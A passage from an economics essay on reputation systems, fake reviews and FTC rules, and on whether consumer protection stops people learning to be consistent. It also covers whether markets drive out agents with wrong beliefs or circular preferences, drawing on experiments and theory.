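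The experiment compared an established name with new ones, so a seller who ruins one name and registers another loses roughly $1.20 on each later sale. Over 19 sales that is about $23, more than the $15 the seller could steal by taking payment for one lot and not sending it. But a seller who took payment for 30 lots in one week and sent nothing would collect $450, perhaps before the first complaint appeared. The lost $1.20 per sale would add up to that much only after about 375 sales.

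A second experiment tested the effect of bad ratings. The researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two complaints that the goods were worse than described. Swanson then listed 35 more pairs. The names with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%, a difference that chance could easily produce in so small a sample. The names without complaints did not get higher prices either.

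The buyers were probably wrong to ignore the complaints. In earlier eBay data, new sellers with clean records caused problems in 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for new sellers with one past complaint. Resnick and colleagues think most bidders looked only at the overall score, which one complaint barely changed, and didn't click through to the details. They report later evidence for this from Cabral and Hortaçsu's *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

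Bad ratings can also weaken a seller's reason to behave well. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, the first negative rating lowers a seller's sales and prices. With less to lose, the seller makes less effort and gets further negative ratings sooner. Sellers with bad records are more likely to leave, and may come back under another name.

Until May 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a bad rating by giving the buyer one, which discouraged honest complaints. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that the marketplace's overall quality improved after eBay stopped this. More accurate ratings could have helped by driving bad sellers out or by making them behave better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) conclude that better behaviour was the main reason. Sellers with poor ratings tended to improve, though they still did worse than others.

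### Whether guarantees replace reputation

eBay also gives badges to sellers who meet its standards and offers a guarantee that protects buyers when a purchase goes wrong. A guarantee could undermine the badge. Suppose an item is worth $100 to a buyer, and that 5% of sellers without a badge cheat but only 1% of those with one do. The buyer should be willing to pay up to $4 more to a seller with a badge. If a guarantee covers 80% of any loss, the difference falls to 80 cents, so sellers have less reason to earn a badge or to worry about losing it. But if eBay recovers the refund from the seller, the guarantee also takes away most of the profit from cheating.

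*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) found that the guarantee reduced the extra amount buyers paid sellers with a badge, so buyers treated it as a partial replacement for reputation. Yet sellers' quality rose, and low-quality sellers left the site at a higher rate. In terms of the example, the gain from cheating apparently fell by more than the reward for honesty.

The result may depend on who pays for refunds, as it does with cards. If a platform refunds buyers but lets dishonest sellers keep the money, it makes buyers less careful without making cheating less profitable. On Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay, stronger buyer protection coincided with worse seller ratings and slower growth.

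### Fake reviews and the American rule

A seller can also buy a good reputation. For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio collected data from private online groups, many of them on Facebook, where Amazon sellers buy reviews. They tracked the products' ratings, sales ranks, advertising and prices. In a shorter overview, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, they report that some of the products already had many reviews and high ratings. Ratings rose significantly but briefly around the time of the purchases. They used a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of fake reviews from that of other promotion, and found that manipulating ratings had a large effect on sales.

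Platforms can catch some sellers who buy fake reviews. These sellers have to buy from a fairly small group of people, so the same reviewers keep appearing on otherwise unrelated products. In an interview for Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, a researcher says this pattern identifies these sellers' products with high accuracy.

In the United States, the FTC's Consumer Reviews Rule has banned fake reviews, including ones written by AI, since October 2024. According to Everything-PR News' *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it also bars businesses from paying for reviews only if they are favourable, hiding that a reviewer works for them, or withholding low ratings while claiming to show every rating. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. If a fake review earns a seller $20, the maximum penalty should deter it if the chance of having to pay exceeds about one in 2,700.

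The FTC took its first public step to enforce the rule 14 months after it came into force, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* reports. The same month, according to DLA Piper (2025), the FTC cancelled its settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tools included one for generating consumer reviews. In May 2026 the Justice Department and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service under the rule. Inside Privacy reports that they accuse the company of obtaining fake reviews from sources including employees and family members, and are asking for civil penalties.

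The clothing retailer Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle an FTC case that was partly about its customer reviews. The FTC says Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain helpful words, but delayed or blocked lower ratings with the same words. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from shoppers who had returned their purchases (Richards (2026), in *Did you order from Shein?*). A cautious buyer would most want to read those shoppers' opinions. The settlement, which also covers late deliveries and other complaints, still needs a court's approval, and Shein told the Associated Press that it was not admitting liability (D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*).

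### Practices that every seller shares

Even honest ratings punish a seller only if buyers can find a better one. Suppose all ten hotels in a town have 4.1 stars and add a surprise $30 fee at checkout. A guest angry about the fee at one hotel will pay it at the next, so no hotel loses future profit by charging it. The rewards that ratings bring to good sellers also depend on comparison. Elfenbein and McManus (2013), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, found that a quality badge on eBay's British site helped sellers more in categories where few others had one.

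A review that warns about the fee may still help its readers. It also spares the hotels' rivals the expense of explaining hidden fees, which is one part of Laibson's curse of education. But customers who learn to avoid a fee may have no reason to leave the seller that charges it.

Customers may blame themselves instead of the seller. A gym member who pays for months without going may regret their own laziness and still think the gym is excellent. A cap on fees or a rule about cancellation has an advantage over ratings in such cases, because it applies to every seller at once and doesn't rely on customers to complain.

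### Who has to be consistent

Ratings let buyers take less care. Someone who trusts a seller's score doesn't need to know how to spot a forged postcard. They don't need very consistent standards either, because the moods of hundreds of raters largely average out. eBay buyers also had scores, but these mattered little because sellers could wait for payment before sending anything.

A reputation system shifts part of the need for consistency from buyers to the sellers they rate, who have to be much more predictable. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that eBay sellers received negative ratings only 1% of the time. A seller who annoyed one buyer in twenty by sending goods late whenever they were in a bad mood would look much worse than most rivals.

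Reputation systems require sellers to be coherent in how they treat customers, not in their preferences in general. A seller with circular preferences about their own purchases can keep a perfect score by sending every order on time. A perfect score also doesn't prove good intentions, since a thief can coherently follow a plan to earn good ratings for a year and then steal from 30 buyers at once.

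Buyers can also acquire a reputation that harms them. Fraudsters trade lists of people who have already paid once, because they are more likely than strangers to pay again. People in trouble can attract exploiters even if they are on no list. In October 2026 the FTC sued Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sextortion, a crime in which someone threatens to publish intimate pictures. The complaint says the company charged between $1,499 and $20,000 for the first phase of its services (Smalley, 2026). The agency also accuses it of deceptive review practices, so checking the ratings may not have protected the victims (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme*, 2026). A federal court has temporarily halted the business.

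A bad reputation of this kind raises the number of exploitation attempts a year, which is q in the formula for the gain from coherence. In the original example, an inconsistent agent under protection lost $100 a year, less than the $150 cost of becoming coherent. If word of its inconsistency spread and attempts rose from ten to twenty a year, it would lose $200 a year under the same protection, and becoming coherent would leave it $50 better off.

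Lists of fraud victims don't have this effect, because more consistent preferences would not protect the victims from lies. A company's records of which customers postpone payments or never cancel come closer, since they identify people whose plans and actions don't match. Customers usually can't see these records, which the company can use to decide whom to target with its next offer.

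## Whether protection stops people learning to be consistent

Customers rarely see a company's records of their lapses, but they notice some of the money those lapses cost them and may change their behaviour. Refunds, fee caps and cancellation rights reduce these losses. If people become consistent mainly because inconsistency has cost them money, protection could leave them as easy to exploit as before, and exposed to losses whenever it fails.

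### Moral hazard and cognitive hazard

A driver whose insurer will replace a stolen car has less reason to lock it, which economists call moral hazard. In *Government Regulation of Irrationality*, Klick and Mitchell describe a second danger, cognitive hazard, in which a bias does more harm because something shields people from its effects. The insured driver knows how to lock a car and doesn't bother, whereas someone whose bank quietly refunds every late fee may never find out that they are bad at remembering due dates. They will then pay the fees in full when they move to a stricter bank.

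Klick and Mitchell do not rule out legal protection. They want regulators to weigh the harm a bias does against how much protection would worsen it, and to ask whether training people out of it would take fewer resources. They would do nothing about some biases, because people differ so much in how prone they are to them.

*Consumer protection and the incentive to become informed* (Armstrong, Vickers and Zhou, 2008) presents a model in which a price cap can make everyone pay more. Armstrong works through an example in a book from the Swedish Competition Authority (Konkurrensverket, 2012). Suppose many firms sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make and is worth $100 to every buyer. A buyer who makes no effort sees one firm's price. A buyer who puts in $5 worth of effort sees two prices and takes the lower.

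The firms can't all settle on one price. If they all charged the same price above cost, any firm could undercut the others slightly and win every buyer who compares. If they all charged cost, any firm could raise its price and still sell to buyers who had seen no other. Prices therefore vary, which makes comparing worthwhile, and more buyers compare until doing so saves them only $5 on average. At that point about 95% of buyers compare, and everyone pays about $10, counting the effort of comparing.

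Suppose the government now caps the price at $50. If 95% of buyers still compared, all prices would halve, but so would the saving from comparing, to about $2.50. That is too little to justify the effort, so some buyers stop. Firms then charge more because more of their customers see no rival's price, and this continues until comparing saves $5 again. At that point only 74% of buyers compare, everyone's total expense is about $17, counting the effort of comparing as $5, and firms' income has risen from about $5 per customer to $13.

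According to Armstrong's *Economic Models of Consumer Protection Policies* (2011), a price cap always does harm if all buyers find comparing prices equally hard and prices still vary under the cap. If some buyers always compare and the rest never do, the cap doesn't change how much anyone compares, and it helps everyone.

Evidence from American credit cards is ambiguous. Between 1979 and 1989 many states capped card interest rates, often at 18%, and Knittel and Stango found that for much of the period average rates were higher in those states than in states without a cap. They think the cap gave card issuers an obvious high rate to settle on without agreeing on it. Armstrong suggests that customers may instead have shopped around less.

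The Credit CARD Act of 2009 limited fees instead of interest rates. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues used data on more than 150 million accounts in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2014) and found that the limits cut borrowing costs by 1.7% of balances a year, and by more than 5.5% for customers with the lowest credit scores. On a $2,000 balance, that saves $34 a year overall and more than $110 for customers with the lowest scores. Few people compare late fees before they choose a card, so the limits probably did little to discourage comparison.

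### When the seller chooses how much to take

The buyers in Armstrong's model are coherent from the start and only need to learn about prices. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) models customers who want one thing when they sign a contract and another when the time comes to act. Customers who put effort into understanding this about themselves choose a contract that doesn't exploit it. They make the effort if the loss they would avoid outweighs it, so a seller who takes more from each naive customer will have fewer naive customers.

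Suppose the effort of understanding the contract costs customers between $0 and $100, spread evenly across that range. If the seller takes x dollars from each customer who doesn't make the effort, x% of customers will make it, and the seller earns an average of x(1 − x/100) dollars per customer. This is highest at $50, when half the customers make the effort. If customers never made the effort, the seller would take as much as the contract allowed, so those who do make it also protect those who don't.

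If a regulator now introduces a warning that rescues one in five of the customers who made no effort, the effort becomes less worthwhile, since a customer who skips it may be rescued anyway. The seller can raise the loss to $62.50 and still have half of customers make the effort, because 80% of $62.50 is $50. Customers who skip it still lose $50 on average, but those whom the warning misses now lose $62.50. Balzer and Young call this cognitive moral hazard. In their full model, a larger loss can also make the contract less efficient, which limits how much the seller will raise it, but they find that a stronger warning policy can still leave consumers worse off overall.

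Competing sellers have less reason than a monopolist to limit how much they exploit their customers. A seller that did so would have to offer a less tempting contract, and would lose its customers to rivals. Competition can therefore increase exploitation, although it also passes some of the profits back to customers.

The formula for the yearly gain from coherence uses a fixed loss, L, per successful attempt. If sellers respond as they do in this model, weaker coherence pressure will raise L, and protection will help customers less than the formula implies.

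The argument depends on customers knowing what their ignorance costs them, which is odd when they are ignorant of their own future behaviour. Balzer and Young acknowledge this tension, but reply that people may know they are prone to such mistakes in general, or may learn more readily from experience and advice when the losses are larger. Whether losses do lead people to learn is therefore an empirical question.

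### Insurance that costs careful people less

The economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker showed in 1972 that insured people may take more care than uninsured ones, provided the insurer charges them less for reducing the chance of a loss. A householder who gets a discount for fitting a better lock gains from the lock even if the insurer would pay for anything stolen.

Let m be the yearly discount that a coherent customer receives. The formula becomes:

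yearly gain from becoming coherent = (1 − d)(1 − r)qL + m − c

In the original example, the agent got $100 a year back, and becoming coherent would have left it $50 worse off. But if an insurer makes those repayments, a customer who can't fall for a money pump saves the insurer $100 a year, so the insurer can afford to offer a $100 discount. With that discount, becoming coherent leaves the agent $50 better off.

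When the discount equals the insurer's full saving, (1 − d)rqL, the gain from coherence is (1 − d)qL − c, which does not depend on r. Repayment then no longer weakens the pressure to be coherent. Deterrence still does, but only because it leaves fewer losses for coherence to prevent.

However, an insurer can inspect a lock but not a customer's preferences. If it recognised only half of its coherent customers, their average discount would be $50 and the gain from coherence would be zero. It could base the discount on past claims, but then people who had believed a clever lie would lose it too, and some victims would stop reporting losses. Most consumer protection doesn't try to distinguish careful customers from careless ones, and costs both the same.

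Protection can still give some people more reason to learn. Wickelgren, in *The effect of consumer inferences on privacy regulation when information is costly*, models a ban on the products that intrude most on privacy. People who have little to fear stop checking, since whatever remains on sale is safe enough for them. But some people with more to lose, who would have refused such products without looking, start checking because they have a better chance of finding a harmless one. Fraud can also keep people from getting practice at buying, because those who can't tell honest sellers from crooks do best to stay out of the market (*Consumer Overdose and Why Consumer Protection is Good For Competition*).

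### Money pumps in the laboratory

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, tried a money pump on real people. Participants chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and put a price on each. Those who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher had to make a cycle of trades that lost them money. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, recount that participants quickly stopped giving exploitable answers. They also avoided such answers in new tasks of the same type.

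*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) tested whether people also became more consistent in choices that nobody was exploiting, using hypothetical gambles for experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. Participants who had faced a money pump elsewhere did become more consistent, mainly by lowering the value they put on the long shot. Cherry and Shogren later replaced the real losses with made-up examples of money pumps and found the same effects, so participants could learn to be more consistent without losing money.

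Ordinary markets don't teach people to be consistent by money-pumping them. Loomes and colleagues note that people seldom meet an open money pump outside a confidence trick. They suspect that people protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, than by having consistent preferences. They therefore tested whether trading alone makes people consistent, without a money pump.

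In an experiment, 175 students in 33 groups of five or seven bought and sold two bets in auctions. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18, and the safer bet an 81% chance of £4. After each of six rounds, the students learned the market price and whether they had traded. At the end, they chose between the two bets.

People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. This gap faded over the rounds, and by the sixth, the difference between market prices in the buying and selling auctions was no longer statistically significant. Preference reversals, however, remained about as common. Based on selling prices, 59 of the 175 students were inconsistent in the first round and 61 in the last. Based on buying prices, the number went from 49 to 53.

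The auction's feedback may explain the difference. A student who paid more for a bet than it was worth to them could see the mistake and bid less next time. But nobody in the auction compared a student's prices for the two bets with their choice between them, so no student lost money through this inconsistency, whereas Chu and Chu's participants lost money through it within minutes.

Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests more strongly that people learn to be consistent. In a 2003 field experiment at a market for sports cards, John List found that the gap between buying and selling values was smallest among the most experienced traders. In a later study of more than 800 people, List and Daniel Millimet concluded that market experience makes preferences more consistent. But comparisons between veterans and beginners could overstate learning if inconsistent traders left the market before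 becoming veterans.

### Credit card fees and forgetting

A credit card fee is a real loss that comes soon after the mistake and is listed by name on the bill. In *Learning in the Credit Card Market*, Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues (2013) followed customers through four million monthly statements. Paying a fee in one month cut fee payments in the next by 40%. Over the first four years of an account, monthly fees fell by 75%. In the 2008 version of the study, fees on a new account were $15 a month, so a 75% fall would bring them below $4.

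Customers also forgot 10% or more of what they knew each month, which leaves about half after six months. People with higher incomes learned twice as fast as those with lower incomes and forgot half as fast. Poorer customers, who can least afford fees, may therefore learn the least from them, and a fee cap would reduce their learning less than it would for richer customers.

Even a lasting fall in fees wouldn't prove that anyone had become more consistent. A cardholder can end late fees by setting up an automatic payment and still be just as forgetful about other bills.

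### Relying on good defaults

In an experiment, Thomas de Haan and Jona Linde tested what happens when people get used to good defaults and then lose them. A default is the option a person gets unless they pick another. NHH's *Default options can lead to poorer choices* describes two groups who made repeated choices, one with defaults that were always good and the other with random defaults. The first group almost always picked the default, and the second group still picked it more often than other options. After 25 rounds, the first group's defaults became random too.

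De Haan and Linde, in *‘Good Nudge Lullaby’*, report that after defaults stopped being reliably good, people who had been given good ones followed defaults more than the other group did. This hurt their results. The study is the best direct evidence that protection can leave people less able to look after themselves. But it is sensible to follow a default that has always been right, and the later harm has to be weighed against the benefit of 25 rounds of good choices. The harm could be larger outside the laboratory, where a seller may choose a default because it is bad for the customer.

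Armstrong suspects that use-by dates on food have had a similar effect, since shoppers who rely on them may no longer be able to tell by smell whether meat is safe. It is still unclear whether refunds have made bank customers careless, partly because so few people in Britain know the refund scheme exists.

### Which losses people learn from

In their forthcoming law review article *The Consumer Protection Paradox*, Justin Hurwitz and Gregory Dickinson propose deciding which losses the law should leave alone by asking whether a loss gives feedback clear enough to learn from. Some losses work as "tuition" because they are limited and show the buyer what went wrong. Buyers learn nothing from others because the harm comes late, stays hidden, or arrives amid confusion the seller created on purpose.

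Hurwitz and Dickinson match different kinds of harm to different responses. A modest late fee looks like a loss the law could leave in place. When someone has forgotten a subscription, the law could restore the feedback by making the company send a reminder before each renewal. Where a single mistake could ruin someone, the law could limit the loss without making them click through another warning. Prohibition makes most sense where buyers have no realistic chance of learning, as when a mechanic replaces parts that were working.

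Studies that Balzer and Young review mostly fit this division. Payday loans are expensive, and people often take them out repeatedly. Allcott and colleagues (2022) found that only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how much they would borrow in future. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that people regularly fail to cancel subscriptions they no longer value, and argue that each charge is too small to be worth monitoring. But Enke and colleagues (2023) found that even very high stakes improved people's choices only slightly, though they made people think harder.

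Many of the most expensive mistakes give little feedback. A worker may roll over a pension only once, and won't know for decades how much they have lost to fees. Even then, they can't see what another choice would have earned. Protecting them from such a loss prevents very little learning, because they would have learned almost nothing from it in time to use.

It is harder to say whether people who do learn become more coherent in general. Cherry and colleagues' grizzly bear result suggests that they sometimes do. So does an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann (2022), in which participants at first overestimated how much work they would do, then made better predictions after watching themselves and applied the lesson to related tasks. But like the gym members, they became better at predicting their own behavior, not more coherent. And participants who faced a money pump mostly learned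 to put a lower price on long shots, a rule that is useful for bets but doesn't apply to gym contracts.

People can remain inconsistent even in a market they know well. List found that professional sports card dealers still made the "more is less" mistake of valuing a collection less when it contains extra items of low value. In *Cognitive Errors, Individual Differences, and Paternalism*, Rachlinski (2006) reviewed research on who avoids such errors and concluded that experience and training help only in limited circumstances.

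Klick and Mitchell's worry therefore seems justified for particular skills, such as comparing prices or questioning a default, but much less so for coherence as a whole. Losses seldom make people coherent in general, so protection prevents little of that learning. The law may be able to refund losses and still let people learn the particular skills, since made-up examples worked in Cherry and Shogren's experiment. A bank could refund a customer's first late fee and show them what it would have cost. If customers forget as quickly as Agarwal's cardholders did, the bank would have to keep reminding them.

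## Whether markets drive out inconsistent agents

A bank customer who never learns to pay on time keeps losing money, and so has less to spend or invest than customers who do. Economists have long argued that this kind of selection can make markets more rational even if nobody in them learns anything. As foolish traders lose wealth to sensible ones, they have less influence on prices.

Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace the idea to the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman in the early 1950s. Friedman used it to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits. Alchian was more careful. He compared business to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone is dawdling, since selection can only act on the kinds of behaviour that already exist.

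### Betting on a biased coin

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. Ann knows this, but Bob is certain that the coin is fair and never changes his mind. Each starts with $100 and bets all their money on every flip, split according to what they believe. On the first flip, Ann puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails, and Bob puts $50 on each. They then share the $200 in proportion to what each bet on the side that came up.

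If the coin lands heads, Ann gets $109 and Bob $91. If it lands tails, Ann gets $89 and Bob $111. Each head multiplies the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Six heads and four tails therefore multiply it by 1.2⁶ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.22. The table shows what happens if exactly 60% of the flips are heads.

| Flips | Ann | Bob | Price of a ticket that pays $1 on heads |
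|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100.00 | $100.00 | 55.0 cents |
| 100 | $176.44 | $23.56 | 58.8 cents |
| 200 | $196.50 | $3.50 | 59.8 cents |
| 300 | $199.53 | $0.47 | 60.0 cents |

The price is an average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) uses an example like this to show how a market can seem to learn even though neither trader does, since Ann knew the answer from the start and Bob never learns it. The price exactly matches the estimate of an observer who starts by giving Ann's and Bob's theories equal weight and updates on each flip.

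Selection takes time, and luck can hide its effects. After 100 flips there is still about an 18% chance that Bob is ahead. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a market in which traders disagree forever. Lucky bold bets make some of them extremely rich for a while, and prices then reflect those traders' views.

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley 2006) prove general versions of the result. In a complete market, where traders can bet on every possible event, if all traders are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, the share of wealth held by anyone whose beliefs stay wrong shrinks toward zero. Bob, for example, thinks a long run of flips with 60% heads is practically impossible, so he sells his claim to money in that case at a very low price and has little left when it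 happens.

Patience matters because traders can also lose their share by spending it. If Ann spends 5% of her wealth after each flip and Bob only 2%, Bob eventually owns nearly everything, and the price settles at 50 cents.

### Wrong beliefs and inconsistent preferences

These theorems concern accurate beliefs, not coherence. Bob is coherent, so no money pump would work on him, but he loses his money because he is wrong about the coin.

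Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) show in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* that a trader who learns to invest nearly as well as the best fixed strategy can still lose everything to a faster learner. They also study traders who break the rules of probability by making tiny random errors in how much weight they give to new evidence. Competitors who learn the truth drive these traders out, even if the errors average zero. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that markets drive out incoherent traders. But a trader who follows the rules perfectly fares no better if the truth was not among the possibilities they considered.

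Even a coherent agent with accurate beliefs may not survive. If Ann cared only about her average winnings, she would put all her money on heads whenever a ticket cost less than 60 cents, and the first tail would ruin her. The theorems exclude such people by assuming that nobody willingly risks being left with nothing.

A third bettor, Carl, knows the coin as well as Ann does but has circular preferences about something else, and loses 1% of his wealth to a money pump between flips. The theorems don't cover his case, but simple arithmetic shows that his wealth halves relative to Ann's about every 69 flips. He still outlasts Bob, whose mistaken belief costs him about 2% a flip. The speed of selection against inconsistent preferences therefore depends on how much money they still cost after any competition or refunds. If competition between sellers eliminates Carl's loss, or a refund rule returns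 the 1%, he keeps pace with Ann indefinitely even though his preferences are still circular.

### How limits on trading prevent ruin

In *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (2015), Blume, Cogley and colleagues ask whether people with wrong beliefs would be better off if they could make fewer bets. In their main example, chance decides each year which of two people earns $40,000 and which earns $20,000 (figures scaled to an average income of $30,000). The two can insure each other against bad years, but one is a pessimist who puts his chance of a bad year at 55% when it is 50%. He therefore buys too much insurance, which amounts to betting that he will have a bad year.

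In a complete market he can pledge all his future income to pay for these bets. After 100 years his average spending has fallen from about $29,600 to $25,900, and he owes about $91,000. In the very long run his spending approaches zero. He thinks he has merely been unlucky and still expects to become rich. (A fall of 12% in a century also suggests that selection against modest errors may be too slow to matter within a human lifetime.)

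A borrowing limit stops this decline. Once the pessimist reaches the limit, he can't pledge any more of his income, so he can use later good years to rebuild his wealth. With a limit of $60,000, his long-run average spending is about $29,000, compared with $17,000 when the limit is $480,000. A tax on trades protects him less well because it slows his losses without capping them, and it also slows his recovery.

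The strictest rule that Blume and colleagues consider forbids bets and allows only saving and borrowing at a fixed interest rate. The pessimist then saves for the bad years he expects, and after 100 years his average spending has risen to about $31,600. His pessimism, which impoverished him in the complete market, now makes him richer, but he would still do better with an accurate belief because he puts off too much of his spending.

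Traders who are wrong can also survive for other reasons. Blume and Easley show that when some bets are unavailable, optimists may push the price of an asset so high that accurate traders choose to spend their money instead of investing it, so the accurate traders' share of wealth shrinks. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang 2026) presents a model in which careless traders persist because careful traders, while profiting from their mistakes, also make trading cheaper for them.

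### Judging a bet that both sides want

Economists usually count a trade as an improvement if both parties expect to gain from it. Ann and Bob both expect to gain from betting at 55 cents, but only because they disagree. Blume and colleagues call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term from the philosopher Philippe Mongin. They describe a town in which everyone wants to renovate a shopping street, half because they think it will attract tourists and half because they think it won't. Half the town will be disappointed whether or not the tourists come.

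They therefore judge each market by the true probabilities instead of the traders' beliefs. Since a regulator doesn't know the true probabilities either, they measure how well the worse-off person does under the worst combination of true probabilities and beliefs within some range. If the true probability and both traders' beliefs can lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, replacing the complete market with simple saving and borrowing is worth a permanent 22% rise in spending. The $60,000 borrowing limit is worth 20%.

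These gains are so large partly because the standard is based only on the worst case. If the true probability were 50% and people's beliefs were within one percentage point of it, the complete market would be better. The researchers also tried a test that counts a restriction as an improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off. In more than half of the combinations of beliefs they examined, the test was inconclusive because allowing only saving and borrowing left one person better off and the other worse off than in the complete market.

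Limits on trading also reduce useful insurance. A person who has only a savings account can't arrange to receive money in exactly the years when their income is low. In one example the best borrowing limit is 36% of a year's income, only slightly more than the 33% that people with accurate beliefs would need to smooth their incomes. Tighter limits make asset prices more volatile. The model leaves out any effect on how hard people work or how carefully they invest, so it can't measure moral hazard.

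Protection also keeps mistaken beliefs in prices. If a rule guaranteed Bob a quarter of the wealth, the heads ticket would settle at 57.5 cents instead of 60. But selection can make prices worse too, as *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out, because opposite errors no longer cancel once one trader owns everything. Suppose Ann believed that heads had a 70% chance. With equal wealth, she and Bob would set the price at 60 cents, which is correct. But Bob's error costs him slightly less than Ann's costs her, so he would slowly take her money and the price would fall to 50 cents.

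### Credit limits, bankruptcy and income floors

Credit card limits, and rules that make lenders check whether a customer can repay, work like the borrowing limit in the model. They stop people from staking much of their future income on a mistake.

Bankruptcy can relieve a borrower after he has lost money. At 4% interest, the pessimist's debt of $91,000 costs him over $3,600 a year, which he could spend again if a court cancelled the debt. Bankruptcy also limits borrowing in advance, because lenders who expect a court to cancel a debt will lend less. Creditors bear the loss at first and may recover it by charging other borrowers more, as shops do with chargebacks.

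An income floor, such as a welfare benefit or a law that stops creditors from taking all of someone's wages, guarantees a person some money however badly they have traded. A state pension that its owner can't sell or borrow against goes further, because it keeps the money out of the betting. Blume and colleagues note that the case for privatising social security relies partly on the assumption that barriers to trade are harmful. Their argument weakens that assumption, although privatisation raises many other questions.

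Most people have a simpler protection because they earn their living from work and not from trading. If Bob brought a new wage to the market every month, he would never disappear from it, but other traders would also have new money to win from him. Income can therefore keep a person solvent without making them any less profitable to exploit.

### Traders who bid at random

Market rules can also produce results that economists usually credit to the intelligence of traders. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, ran auctions that replaced people with programs that bid at random. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, each market had 12 traders, divided into buyers who knew what an item was worth to them and sellers who knew what it cost them. The programs picked random prices between 1 and 200 and had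 no memory. Some could bid any amount, while others could not buy above their value or sell below their cost.

Gode and Sunder measured the total gains from trade as a share of the largest gains possible. Graduate business students achieved close to 99%, and so did random programs that had to avoid losses. Random programs without that restriction achieved about 90%.

Suppose two buyers value an item at $150 and $90, and two sellers can supply it for $60 and $110. The best outcome is a single sale from the $60 seller to the $150 buyer, for a gain of $90. Programs that are allowed to trade at a loss will keep trading until both sellers have sold, which reduces the total gain to $70 whoever buys from whom. If the programs must avoid losses, the other two traders can't make a deal after the best sale, because any price would give at least one of them a loss. The best pair also has a good chance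 of trading first, since the $150 buyer can bid more than the other buyer.

The total gain does not show how well each trader does. The random buyer may pay $140 for something that a more patient buyer could get for $65. These markets also had no clever traders looking to exploit others.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the restriction isn't really a market rule. An auctioneer can stop people from bidding money they don't have, but doesn't know what an item is worth to each buyer and has no reason to stop anyone from overpaying. In their view, Gode and Sunder built some individual rationality into the programs and then credited the market with it. They also dispute that prices settled down. In their simulations of the random traders, prices typically varied about five times as much as in experiments with people.

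Other work also limits the result. Ladley reports that when Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten repeated the simulations, the programs matched human markets well only if supply and demand were roughly symmetric. In the original design, every sale cancelled all outstanding bids and let everyone draw again. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without this feature, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the outcome efficient. The market's other rules then matter, and learning helps a great deal. But Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004), in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box*, found that the original result still holds when traders exchange two goods.

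Gjerstad and Shachat's objection seems right. A rule against losses requires each trader to have a fixed value for each item. The professor in the dean's office has no such value for contract C, because how much he wants it depends on whether he holds A or B. Nobody could write a no-loss rule for him without first deciding which of his preferences to ignore. A company's buyers need not be consistent if the company sets such limits for them, but whoever sets the limits must be consistent.

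### Company boards that can vote in circles

Selection should be strong among companies, which compete hard and can go bankrupt. Yet Bales points out that many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even if every director is consistent. Suppose three directors are choosing a factory site. The first ranks the sites X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If each change of site costs $50,000, the board could vote to move from X to Z, then to Y, then back to X, paying $150,000 to end up where it started.

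Bales suggests that boards still vote this way because they seldom lose much from such circles, or because majority voting has advantages that make up for the losses. Letting one director decide everything would remove the circle, but the company would lose the judgement of the other two. Bales makes the same argument about democracies, which can complete a circle when the government changes.

The example shows that boards can have circular preferences, but it doesn't show that they often do, and Bales doesn't claim it is conclusive. Directors who all want profits will often rank the options in the same order, and a board that had moved its factory twice would probably refuse to vote on a third move. Still, competition has not forced companies to adopt a procedure that prevents circular preferences.

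Survival is also a poor test of how well a company pursues its aims. Blume and Easley describe a model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm tries to pay its owners as much as possible over time. Such a firm keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. A firm that hoards cash can last longer while serving its owners less well. If rival companies' boards also decide by majority vote, they share the same weakness, so competition gives none of them a reason to fix it.

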